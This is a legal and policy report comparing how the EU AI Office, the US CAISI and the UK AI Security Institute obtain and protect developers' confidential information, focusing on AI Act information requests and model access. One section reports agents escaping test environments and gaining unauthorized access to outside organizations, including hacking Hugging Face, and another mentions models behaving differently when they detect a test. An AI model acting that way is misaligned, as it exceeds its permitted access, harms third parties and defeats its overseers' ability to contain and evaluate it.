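# Confidentiality duties of the EU AI Office compared with the US and UK AI institutes

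## The three bodies and the information at stake

The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom each have a public body that examines the most capable AI models. The EU has the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The US has a testing centre in its Commerce Department, best known as CAISI, and the UK has the AI Security Institute, or AISI. All three need information that developers normally keep private, including how they trained a model and how it performed on dangerous tasks. Sometimes they also need the model itself before its release.

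The AI Office can legally require developers to provide such information, while CAISI and AISI receive it only if developers agree to share it. How well the information is protected afterwards depends mostly on other rules.

### The AI Office

The European Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of January 24, 2024, inside the directorate-general that handles its digital policy. The Office's supervisory work comes from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Commission's *AI Act* overview describes the Act as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI anywhere. Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and adds duties for systemic-risk models, whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm.

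The AI Office supervises compliance with that chapter and is the only regulator of the three. Its powers legally belong to the Commission, because the Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission and references to the Office mean the Commission. The general secrecy duties of Commission staff therefore apply to people in the AI Office, in addition to any duties in the Act itself.

### CAISI and its three names

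The US body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Lutnick as promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that the centre stayed in NIST and continued to test models and write guidance, but with more attention to the commercial potential of AI.

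The US centre's latest name appears in the title of its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name almost certainly comes from an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. President Trump signed the order on September 29, 2026, the date on the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The exact date of the centre's name change is less clear. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) still used the old name on July 21, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new one by October 12.

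The new vocabulary does not widen the centre's field. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition of Super Intelligence, which simply points to the existing definition of artificial intelligence in the US Code. An "SI developer" on a NIST page is therefore an AI developer. Both names remain in circulation, and CAISI is the one on the agreements that developers signed in May 2026. (A further trap for anyone reading older documents: until June 2025 the US institute also went by "AISI", the abbreviation its British counterpart still has.)

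CAISI tests AI models but does not regulate them. According to NIST, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A developer that thinks the AI Office asks for too much could plausibly seek CAISI's support, which would be odd because both bodies receive developers' secrets.

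CAISI's place in the US government has become less clear during 2026. It is formally part of NIST, whose director, Arvind Raman, has also been CAISI's acting head since Chris Fall resigned in July after three months in the job. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two unnamed former officials, and The Information's story relies on unnamed serving ones, so the details are uncertain. But both suggest that CAISI is moving closer to the White House. A developer that signed an agreement with a measurement agency therefore has reason to ask whether its information could reach policymakers.

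ABC News also gives CAISI's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and says the centre has stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing needs some qualification, because a NIST news list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on August 14, 2026, and a draft guide under the CAISSI name that is open for comment until February 22, 2027. Neither is much evidence of how CAISI treats American developers' secrets, since anyone can download and test GLM-5.3.

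### AISI

The British government founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, building on the earlier Frontier AI Taskforce, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no separate legal personality, so its staff are civil servants who handle information on the department's behalf.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its institute, states that the institute "is not a regulator". The institute tests models and does research, but it takes no responsibility for a developer's decision to release a model and does not certify any model as safe. It was also to set up channels for sharing information with companies and other governments "on a voluntary basis". The institute's name has since changed, as has the minister several times, but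 its access still depends on consent.

### What developers have to hide

The sensitive information comes in seven main kinds.

- Technical documentation describes a model for readers outside the team that built it. A typical entry is the amount of computing power that went into training.
- Training data and methods are the ingredients and the recipe, for example the proportions in which a developer mixed computer code, books and web pages.
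- Source code is the human-readable text of the developer's programs, such as the software that splits one training run across thousands of chips.
- Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. In practice they are the model: whoever has a copy, and enough chips, can run it. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. A thief with a copy of a closed model's weights would have what Z.ai gave away by choice.
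- Unreleased evaluation results show what a model can do before the public knows, or at a level of detail that the public never gets. One example is a score for how well an unreleased model breaks into computer systems once its developer has switched off the safeguards.
- Security arrangements are the measures that protect everything else. A list of the employees and machines with access to the weights belongs here.
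- Internal measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research are the newest kind. A developer might estimate, say, that its engineers get through experiments twice as fast with its models as without them.

The damage from a leak depends on what is leaked. Stolen weights are dangerous because they contain the complete model, but the files are very large, and a careful tester may never need to hold them because it can query the model on the developer's own machines. A training method, by contrast, can fit into one sentence, which an official can remember without copying any files. Technical documentation loses value as newer models replace the old, while a list of people with access to the weights is most useful to an attacker on the day it leaks.

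Evaluation results are also unusual because the public body often produces them itself. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Because the resulting scores originate in government, a rule that protects only what a company has handed over may not cover them well.

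### Why developers hold back

The obvious worry is that confidential information will reach a developer's rivals. The developer may have found a good training method only after months of failed runs, and a competitor who learns the method can skip those runs. The loss is also permanent, since nobody can make a published method secret again.

Files can also be stolen, including by foreign intelligence services. Each additional holder of a file creates another place to steal it from, where the developer does not control security. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, as printed in the Federal Register (2026), makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". The same passage commits the government to harden its own information systems against attack. This is a sensible commitment, and it implies that a document is not safe merely because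 a government holds it.

Litigation works more slowly. A list of training sources could help an author who is suing over copyright, and an internal test result could help an injured person prove that the developer knew of a danger. Courts can often order a developer to produce such papers anyway, so a claimant may gain nothing new from a public body's copy except the knowledge that the papers exist, which they need before asking for them.

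Developers face the risk of fines mainly in the EU, where candid answers to the AI Office may become evidence against them. Neither CAISI nor AISI can punish anyone for what it learns, but other parts of their governments may have that power. Evaluators from other agencies can take part in CAISI's tests, and TRAINS, its interagency group on national security testing, had members from more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

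### Why governments ask

The UK government made the fullest case for government testing in 2023. It argued that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and no outsider could verify the results. Some tests also need knowledge that only governments have. Judging whether a model helps with a weapon, for example, requires knowing how the weapon works. And ministers could not write good rules for a technology they understood less well than the firms they meant to regulate. The verification argument is somewhat weaker now that CAISI alone has run dozens of tests, but it still applies in part because an outside tester that depends on the developer's consent sees only what the developer chooses to show.

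The US emphasizes security and early access. The June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to a model before its release, and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that earlier drafts had asked for 90. Early access presumably lets defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same model. The AI Office needs to see what a developer did in order to tell whether it obeys the AI Act.

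These purposes conflict with secrecy. A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and the early access in the June order covers certain operators of critical infrastructure as well as the government. The British founding paper has the same tension. It notes that competition law and intellectual property concerns limit what developers tell one another, and proposes the institute as a "trusted intermediary" that could pass information on where appropriate. A developer might find that reassuring or alarming, depending on who decides what is appropriate.

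### Trade secrets, business confidences and public records

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The definitions in EU, US and British law differ in wording but share these two elements. An unpublished training method behind strict access controls qualifies easily. If the developer lets staff post the method online, it stops qualifying, however much it cost to develop.

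Confidential business information is a looser and wider category, with no single definition across the three jurisdictions. It covers commercial information that a company keeps private and whose disclosure could harm it, even if the information gives no technical advantage, such as a planned release date or the terms of a contract for computing power. Some documents are hard to place in either category. A memo recording that a model misbehaved in testing might badly embarrass its developer, but embarrassment does not give the memo commercial value. A lawyer would have to show what a competitor could gain from reading it.

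A public-records law lets people request documents that a public body holds, subject to exemptions. The US and the UK each have a Freedom of Information Act, and the EU's Regulation 1049/2001 applies to the Commission. All three laws contain exemptions for commercially confidential information, though the exemptions differ in strength. A developer therefore cannot assume that a document it gives to a government body will stay private. A journalist, a rival or a claimant's lawyer may ask for it, and an official then has to decide whether an exemption applies.

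### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about whether a developer's secrets are "safe" with a government tend to run together three things:

1. Can the body obtain the information?
2. Must it keep the information secret?
3. What happens if it does not?

Whether a body can compel disclosure, whether it must keep information secret, and whether a developer can be compensated for a leak are separate questions, and the answers can differ within a single body. AISI cannot force a developer to hand over a training method, but an official who leaks one that a developer shared voluntarily may still face discipline or prosecution. The AI Office can compel disclosure and has an express duty of secrecy, but neither fact establishes whether a developer would be compensated after a leak. A promise of confidentiality in an agreement creates a duty of secrecy but may not provide for compensation.

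A developer that shares information by agreement can also respond to a breach by ending the sharing, which gives a testing body that depends on access to the next model a strong reason to prevent breaches. A developer facing a binding demand from the Commission cannot protect itself by withholding information, so it has to rely much more on the law that governs whoever receives it.

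## How the EU AI Office requests documents from developers

Developers of general-purpose AI models must prepare a good deal of documentation before the AI Office asks for any. They send some of it to the Office without being asked and keep the rest on file in case the Office requests it. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the AI Act, these duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

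### What every developer must have ready

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. It requires a developer to keep current technical documentation on how it trained and tested a model and what its evaluations showed (European Commission, *Article 53*). An annex to the Act sets the minimum contents. The developer must provide this documentation when the AI Office or a national authority asks for it, but does not have to send it unprompted.

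The developer must also have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training content, and inform the companies that build its model into their own products. The duty to inform those companies has a reservation for trade secrets and confidential business information, but the duty to give documents to the AI Office does not. A developer can therefore decline to tell a customer how it mixed its training data, but it probably cannot refuse the Office on the same ground. Article 53(7) requires the Office to handle whatever it obtains this way, including trade secrets, according to the secrecy duty in Article 78.

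A developer that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence does not have to keep the technical file, unless the model is a systemic-risk model. For models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, developers generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

### Extra duties for systemic-risk models

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the further duties for systemic-risk models. The developer must evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find its weaknesses, and must document those attacks. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and the machines it runs on, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The resulting records are more sensitive than an ordinary technical file, because a good account of a successful attack can double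 as instructions for repeating it.

Developers send incident reports to the Office without being asked, and the Commission has published a form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

Developers must notify the European Commission of any systemic-risk model. A model belongs to this class if it has what the EU AI Act calls high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 52 of the Act, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from the day the model meets the condition or the day the developer learns that it will. A company planning a large enough training run may therefore have to report a model before it exists, and long before any competitor hears of it. The notification must include information showing that the model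 meets or will meet the condition, which in most cases presumably means a figure for computing power.

The developer can argue in the same notification that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. If the developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as a systemic-risk model on its own initiative. The Commission must also publish a list of these models, but it must protect trade secrets and confidential business information when it does, so it has some room to leave out a model that the public does not know about.

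### Frameworks and model reports under the Code of Practice

Developers that sign the Code of Practice promise to send more. Under its safety and security chapter, which concerns systemic-risk models, they submit a framework describing how they assess and manage systemic risks in general, and a model report describing how they apply it to a particular model.

A model report includes much more than test scores. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in May 2026, quotes several of the requirements. The developer must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including any use in building or checking other models. It must also outline the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. The Code requires only a high-level description, but even that is close to a product roadmap and would interest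 competitors.

Signatories to the Code must give the AI Office unredacted copies of their frameworks. Their model reports must also be unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. An American developer could perhaps use this exception for the results of a classified test with a US agency. The exception does not cover trade secrets. The Code does let developers remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish, so the public version of a model report can contain much less than the version the AI Office receives.

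Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the Code's signatories, and Meta is the best-known company that has not signed, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an article in the legal magazine Lawfare. Companies that have not signed must still show by other adequate means that they meet their duties. Under European Commission guidelines cited by Christoph, they can expect more information requests and will have to give more detail. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission uses them to guide enforcement. For a developer, refusing to sign mostly means answering questions it cannot predict instead of submitting a standard report.

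All these documents travel through EU SEND, the Commission's platform for confidential submissions, which developers must use.

### Informal dialogue

Most contact between the AI Office and developers so far has been informal. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. In the year between, the Office received information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which are discussions with developers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks.

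The European Commission calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* and expects them to continue and possibly intensify. The Office may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

In an informal exchange, a developer can explain a document in person, find out what the Office wants to know and perhaps satisfy it by disclosing less. But the exchange is only partly voluntary, since Article 53(3) obliges developers to cooperate with the Commission as necessary and a formal request can follow an unhelpful answer.

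### Article 91 step by step

The formal power is in Article 91, which the European Commission's *Article 91* page gives in its July 2026 version.

The AI Office may begin the procedure with a structured dialogue with the developer. This step is at the Office's discretion, and the developer cannot object if the Office sends a written request without a dialogue first.

The Commission can then demand the documentation that the developer has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. The second category is much broader because it includes records that the Act does not require developers to create, such as internal emails or test logs, as long as the Commission can explain why it needs them. Necessity is the main limit on this power, and the Commission is the first to judge whether a request is necessary.

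The request itself must contain:

- its legal basis and its purpose;
- the information that the Commission wants;
- the period for answering;
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

A developer that wants to protect its secrets can check each question against the request's statement of purpose and object to any that seems to go beyond that purpose. But the Act sets no minimum period for answering, so the developer may have to do this quickly.

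The developer or its representative in the EU must answer the request. A company answers through the people authorized to act for it by law or by its own statutes. Lawyers may answer on a client's behalf, but the client remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

A request can also start with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The panel cannot demand information from a company itself, so it submits a substantiated request to the Commission. The Commission may then ask the developer for the information if access is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. This means people who are not Commission officials also read the developer's information, and Article 78 has to cover them too.

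Article 91 is about documents and answers. A different article gives the Commission access to the model itself.

### What a bad answer can cost

The maximum fine for a developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The two amounts are equal when turnover is €500 million, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million. Above that the percentage sets the limit:

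| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |

Small companies can fare worse in proportion. For the developer in the top row, the maximum is 15% of a year's turnover.

Under Article 101(1)(b), developers that fail to comply with an information request, or that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. Christoph's article mistakenly gives a lower limit, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for developers that ignore a request or refuse access for an evaluation. According to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, the lower figures apply to misleading information that companies give to national authorities or to notified bodies, the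 organizations that certify high-risk AI products. This is probably the source of the error.

The difference might affect whether a developer conceals a breach. Under the actual text, the maximum fine for hiding the evidence is the same as for the breach itself. With Christoph's figures, a company with a turnover of €10 billion that had broken a safety rule would risk up to €300 million for the breach but at most €100 million for hiding the evidence, so concealment could seem worthwhile.

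The Commission can fine a developer only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest error made despite careful checking should not lead to a fine. The Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the offence, and take account of the developer's commitments under the Code. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's side. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

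The wording in Article 101(1)(b) on fines for misleading information does not mention Article 91, so it could cover what a developer told the AI Office in an informal dialogue. It seems more likely to cover only replies to formal requests, since Article 91 provides for a warning about such fines only in those requests. Still, a cautious developer would check its voluntary statements as carefully as its compulsory ones.

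### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU and followed the process from their side. The date fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on August 26 that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

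The exact number of recipients is not public. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about security, and that the Commission had skipped others because it was already in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions dozens of companies, which is consistent with that figure.

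The Commission asked how developers secure their models and physical infrastructure. Virkkunen said the aim was to prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Office sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal inquiries. It had said it would make formal requests after informal ones failed, and it did so in these cases.

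Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", and those sent to developers of systemic-risk models included additional questions about Article 55. In EU competition cases, and under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can send a simple request or adopt a formal decision that demands information. Companies are legally obliged to answer only the decision, but they can be fined for a misleading answer to a simple request.

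Article 91 of the AI Act provides for one kind of request, requires the developer to supply the information, and does not mention a follow-up decision. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Yet Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request if the developer did not reply, and that the developer would risk a fine only after that. This looks like the two-stage procedure used in competition law. A developer may well get a second request in practice, but the text of the Act gives it little ground to insist on one.

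### OpenAI, Anthropic and the summer's incidents

Two incidents made the requests more urgent. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing.

On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) both relay from that report that the two companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, and that the Office judged the documents insufficient before it sent formal requests. Nobody has published the documents or explained what was missing. The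 episode shows that a voluntary disclosure may not spare a developer a compulsory one, and that the Office may even base its questions on what the developer volunteered.

It is less certain when the two companies received their requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg story that dates the requests to October and describes questions about the breaches themselves, including whether they had affected organizations in the EU. But in a speech in Dublin on October 14, Virkkunen named security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August. My best guess is that there were two rounds, with general questions in August and specific ones about the incidents in October, but some of the October coverage may describe the August letters.

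OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied, and a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that officials were "currently assessing the replies". The contents of the replies remain unknown. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings as early as December 2026, though possibly not until January. The Commission has not yet opened proceedings or found that either company broke the Act.

### Models that stay inside the company

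The incidents happened during testing, which has started a dispute over how far the Commission's powers reach. The dispute matters for secrecy because a developer's best model is often unreleased. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites a May 2026 estimate by the evaluation group METR that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

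Once a model is on the market, the Commission can clearly ask how the developer built it, and the developer cannot refuse on the ground that the work took place in private. The technical file must describe training and testing, and the duty to assess systemic risks covers risks from a model's development. The Commission also considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, according to PPC Land's account of the guidelines.

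The argument that the Act does not cover unreleased models is based on its wording. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Article 2(6) excludes models that exist solely for scientific research, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research or prototyping before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes from this that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He added that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service.

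The case for covering unreleased models begins with the distinction between building a model and using it. An employee who writes code with an unreleased model every day is using it rather than testing it. Pistillo argues that companies usually build such a model into a larger system with access to tools and data, and that putting this system into service for the company's own use can bring it under the Act. According to Mishcon's *Recital 97*, under the introduction to the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer integrates it into its own system and puts that system into service.

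The same recital exempts models used purely for internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but says systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accordingly denies the internal-use exemption to systemic-risk models, which are the models developers are most secretive about.

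This argument has some gaps. The word "always" appears only in the recital, and recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. The recital also excludes models that a developer uses solely for research before their release. The Act also refers to a company's own use "in the Union". An American developer with engineers in Dublin or Paris could meet that condition by giving them the model. If it kept the model on American computers for American staff, the Commission would need another link to the EU, such as use of the model's output there. Pistillo accepts that the meaning of "in the Union" is unsettled, and that the broadest readings of "placing on the market" stretch the phrase's ordinary meaning.

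The Act is harder to apply to a model that escapes from a test than to everyday internal use. A Commission official told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the Act becomes enforceable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

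The comparison explains why a regulator would want the power, but it is weaker evidence that the Act grants it. The Act's duties apply to supplying a model or putting it into service, and a company whose agent breaks out has not intentionally done either. The Commission could point out that the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an unplanned break-in is a poor match for the Act's definition of such testing, which describes a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose.

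Bloomberg's sources mention a more promising route, which is to treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If a developer later released the model, or already had a closely related one on the market, the Commission could ask whether the developer's risk assessment had covered the danger of escape. Euractiv reported earlier that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. OpenAI may have done this simply out of caution, and the notification does not settle whether the Act applied.

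The Commission can probably request information about more conduct than it can punish. Article 91 lets it seek whatever it needs to check the compliance of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell systemic-risk models in the EU. How a company contains a model under test is at least some evidence of how well it protects the models it sells. If a court later decides that the Act did not cover the escapes, the companies might avoid a fine, but Commission officials would already have read their replies.

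## How the EU AI Office gets access to the models themselves

Under Article 91, a developer gives the AI Office its own account of its model. Article 92 lets the Office check that account by testing the model itself. Article 92 is the more serious power for a company worried about its secrets, because the Office's access can extend to the model's weights.

### When the AI Office may evaluate a model

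The European Commission's *Article 92* page, which has the law as it stood on July 27, 2026, gives two grounds for an evaluation.

The AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, but it can do so for this purpose only if the documents and other information it gathered under Article 91 are insufficient. A developer that answers Article 91 requests thoroughly gives the Commission less reason to ask for the model, although the Commission decides what counts as insufficient.

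The Office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, even if it has not first requested information. Article 92 expects such an evaluation "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, but does not require an alert.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send this kind of alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must describe the facts and explain its reasons, and it may include information it gathered on its own initiative. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert, according to the copy of the panel's rules on Springlex (2025).

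On either ground, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states but has no veto. As with information requests, the Office may first hold a structured dialogue, in this case about the developer's internal tests and safeguards.

The request for access has much the same contents as an information request, but it must also give reasons. A developer may have to give access to its model before the Commission opens formal proceedings against it.

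### What access can include

Article 92 names only two forms of access, source code and the application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send prompts to a model and receive its answers. It also refers to "further appropriate technical means and tools".

The European Commission's procedural regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), sets out the details. It entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

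Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission requests access by a formal decision. The decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and the time limit for providing it. It may also set minimum standards for speed and volume. These standards matter because, at one answer a minute, a test of 50,000 questions would take about five weeks.

The regulation lists six forms of access without defining them. The descriptions below follow their ordinary technical meaning.

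| Form of access | What an evaluator could do | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| API | Send prompts and read answers | Little more than a customer sees |
| Internal access | Use the model as staff use it | Unreleased versions and internal tools |
| Source code | Read the programs that train or run the model | Engineering methods |
| Weights | Analyse the model's numbers or retrain it | The complete model |
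| Hosting infrastructure | Inspect the machines and software that run the model | Security arrangements |
| System state | Look inside the running system and change it | How the system works between prompt and answer |

Access may also include every level that the developer grants its own employees, and it "is not limited to" those levels. The Commission could ask for all of them at once. Few employees, if any, have that much access, since a careful developer lets only a small group work with the weights.

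The main limit on the Commission's access is that it must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. If the Commission wants to know whether a model gives dangerous answers to ordinary users, it would struggle to justify requesting the source code. It could justify much more access if it suspected that the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

Developers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. A filter that blocked every question about pathogens would presumably break this rule if the evaluators were testing whether the model helps with biological weapons, but a small delay in each answer would not.

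The regulation leaves open whether access to weights means receiving a copy, so the Commission could inspect them on the developer's machines or demand the files. This is probably the most important choice for security in the procedure, and the Commission will make it in the conditions of each decision.

A developer that objects to those conditions has limited options. It can ask for more time before the deadline passes, giving reasons. It can also challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts, but it must normally comply in the meantime unless a court suspends it.

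Some evaluations might need a continuous flow of data rather than a single test session. Article 14(4) lets the Commission define how and for how long a developer shares information in real time or near real time.

### Switching off the developer's logs

Developers normally record who uses their systems and what those users do. Article 2(3) lets the Commission require a developer to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

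A developer that can read the test questions could train the model to answer them well, or learn which dangers the Commission is worried about. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) supports the rule for this reason. Uuk wrote it for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI.

The drawback of turning off logging is that companies also use logs to notice intruders. If someone stole an evaluator's password while logging was off, the developer might not see its files being copied out. If a training method leaked a month after an evaluation, the developer would also find it hard to show which files the evaluators had opened. Article 2 does not require the Commission to keep its own log.

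The regulation's words "to the extent necessary" allow a compromise but do not require it. A developer could stop recording prompts and answers but still record who connected, when, and how much data they took. The developer would not see the questions but could still detect a large theft.

### Who the outside experts are

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It will probably need them, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, as Mätzler notes.

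Under Article 4, the Commission usually finds experts through a public call for expressions of interest. It can use the responses to build a standing list and later pick experts from it without another competition. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through a procedure in the EU's general financial rules.

Under Article 3, the Commission must assess an expert's independence by considering whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before. It must also look at the expert's contracts with the developer concerned or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months.

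If a consultant had finished a job for a developer eight months ago, the Commission would have to take that contract into account but could still appoint the consultant. Each expert must make a declaration of interest and remain independent throughout the appointment.

Experts must also promise to keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before it appoints them.

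A developer that thinks an expert does not meet the criteria can submit reasoned observations, but it cannot veto the expert. The observations may come late, because the right concerns experts the Commission has already appointed. Article 3 does not expressly oblige the Commission to tell the developer who the experts are, although the developer could hardly use the right without knowing.

The Commission may end an appointment in these cases:

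- a material change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence;
- the expert fails to maintain adequate measures to protect confidential information;
- the developer's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria.

The last test is very demanding, and a developer that can show only a reasonable suspicion of bias does not meet it. In a small drafting error, the provision refers to observations under Article 3(4), although the right to submit them is in Article 3(5).

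A bigger gap is that nothing in Articles 3 and 4 stops an expert who has studied one developer's weights from joining a rival the month after the appointment ends. Uuk proposed a 12-month ban on such jobs, mainly out of concern that experts might write favourable reports to please a future employer. Developers would also have had reason to support the ban, since it would have delayed experts' moves to rivals. The regulation is stricter with outside advisers hired by an accused company to read the Commission's file, who must report any move to a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation.

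The 12-month look-back also seems short in Uuk's comparison with other EU bodies. The European Medicines Agency bars committee members and experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the preceding three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations covering the preceding five years. But few people know how to test advanced models, and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. Uuk accepts this and would have let people come straight from a developer until August 2028.

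### What industry asked for and what it got

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on March 12, 2026 and took comments until April 9. The most detailed security objections came from CCIA Europe (2026), the European arm of a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies. It called the proposed access "unlimited" and wanted the Commission to use APIs first and seek deeper access only as a last resort.

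The table sets CCIA Europe's requests beside the adopted text.

| Request | Adopted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer APIs to deeper access | All forms stay in one list, but access must suit the evaluation's objectives | Partly met |
| Limit staff-level access | Stays, and is not the upper limit | Rejected |
| State a deadline in the request | The decision must include a time limit | Met |
| Keep the developer's logs running | The Commission can still have them disabled | Rejected |
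| Consult developers on real-time data sharing | The Commission may invite proposals | Partly met |
| Let developers object to experts | Developers may submit reasoned observations | Partly met |
| Make experts' security mandatory | The Commission must assess it, and a lapse can end the appointment | Largely met |
| Make experts delete data afterwards | Article 78(2), which includes a duty to delete, applies to experts | Met by reference |
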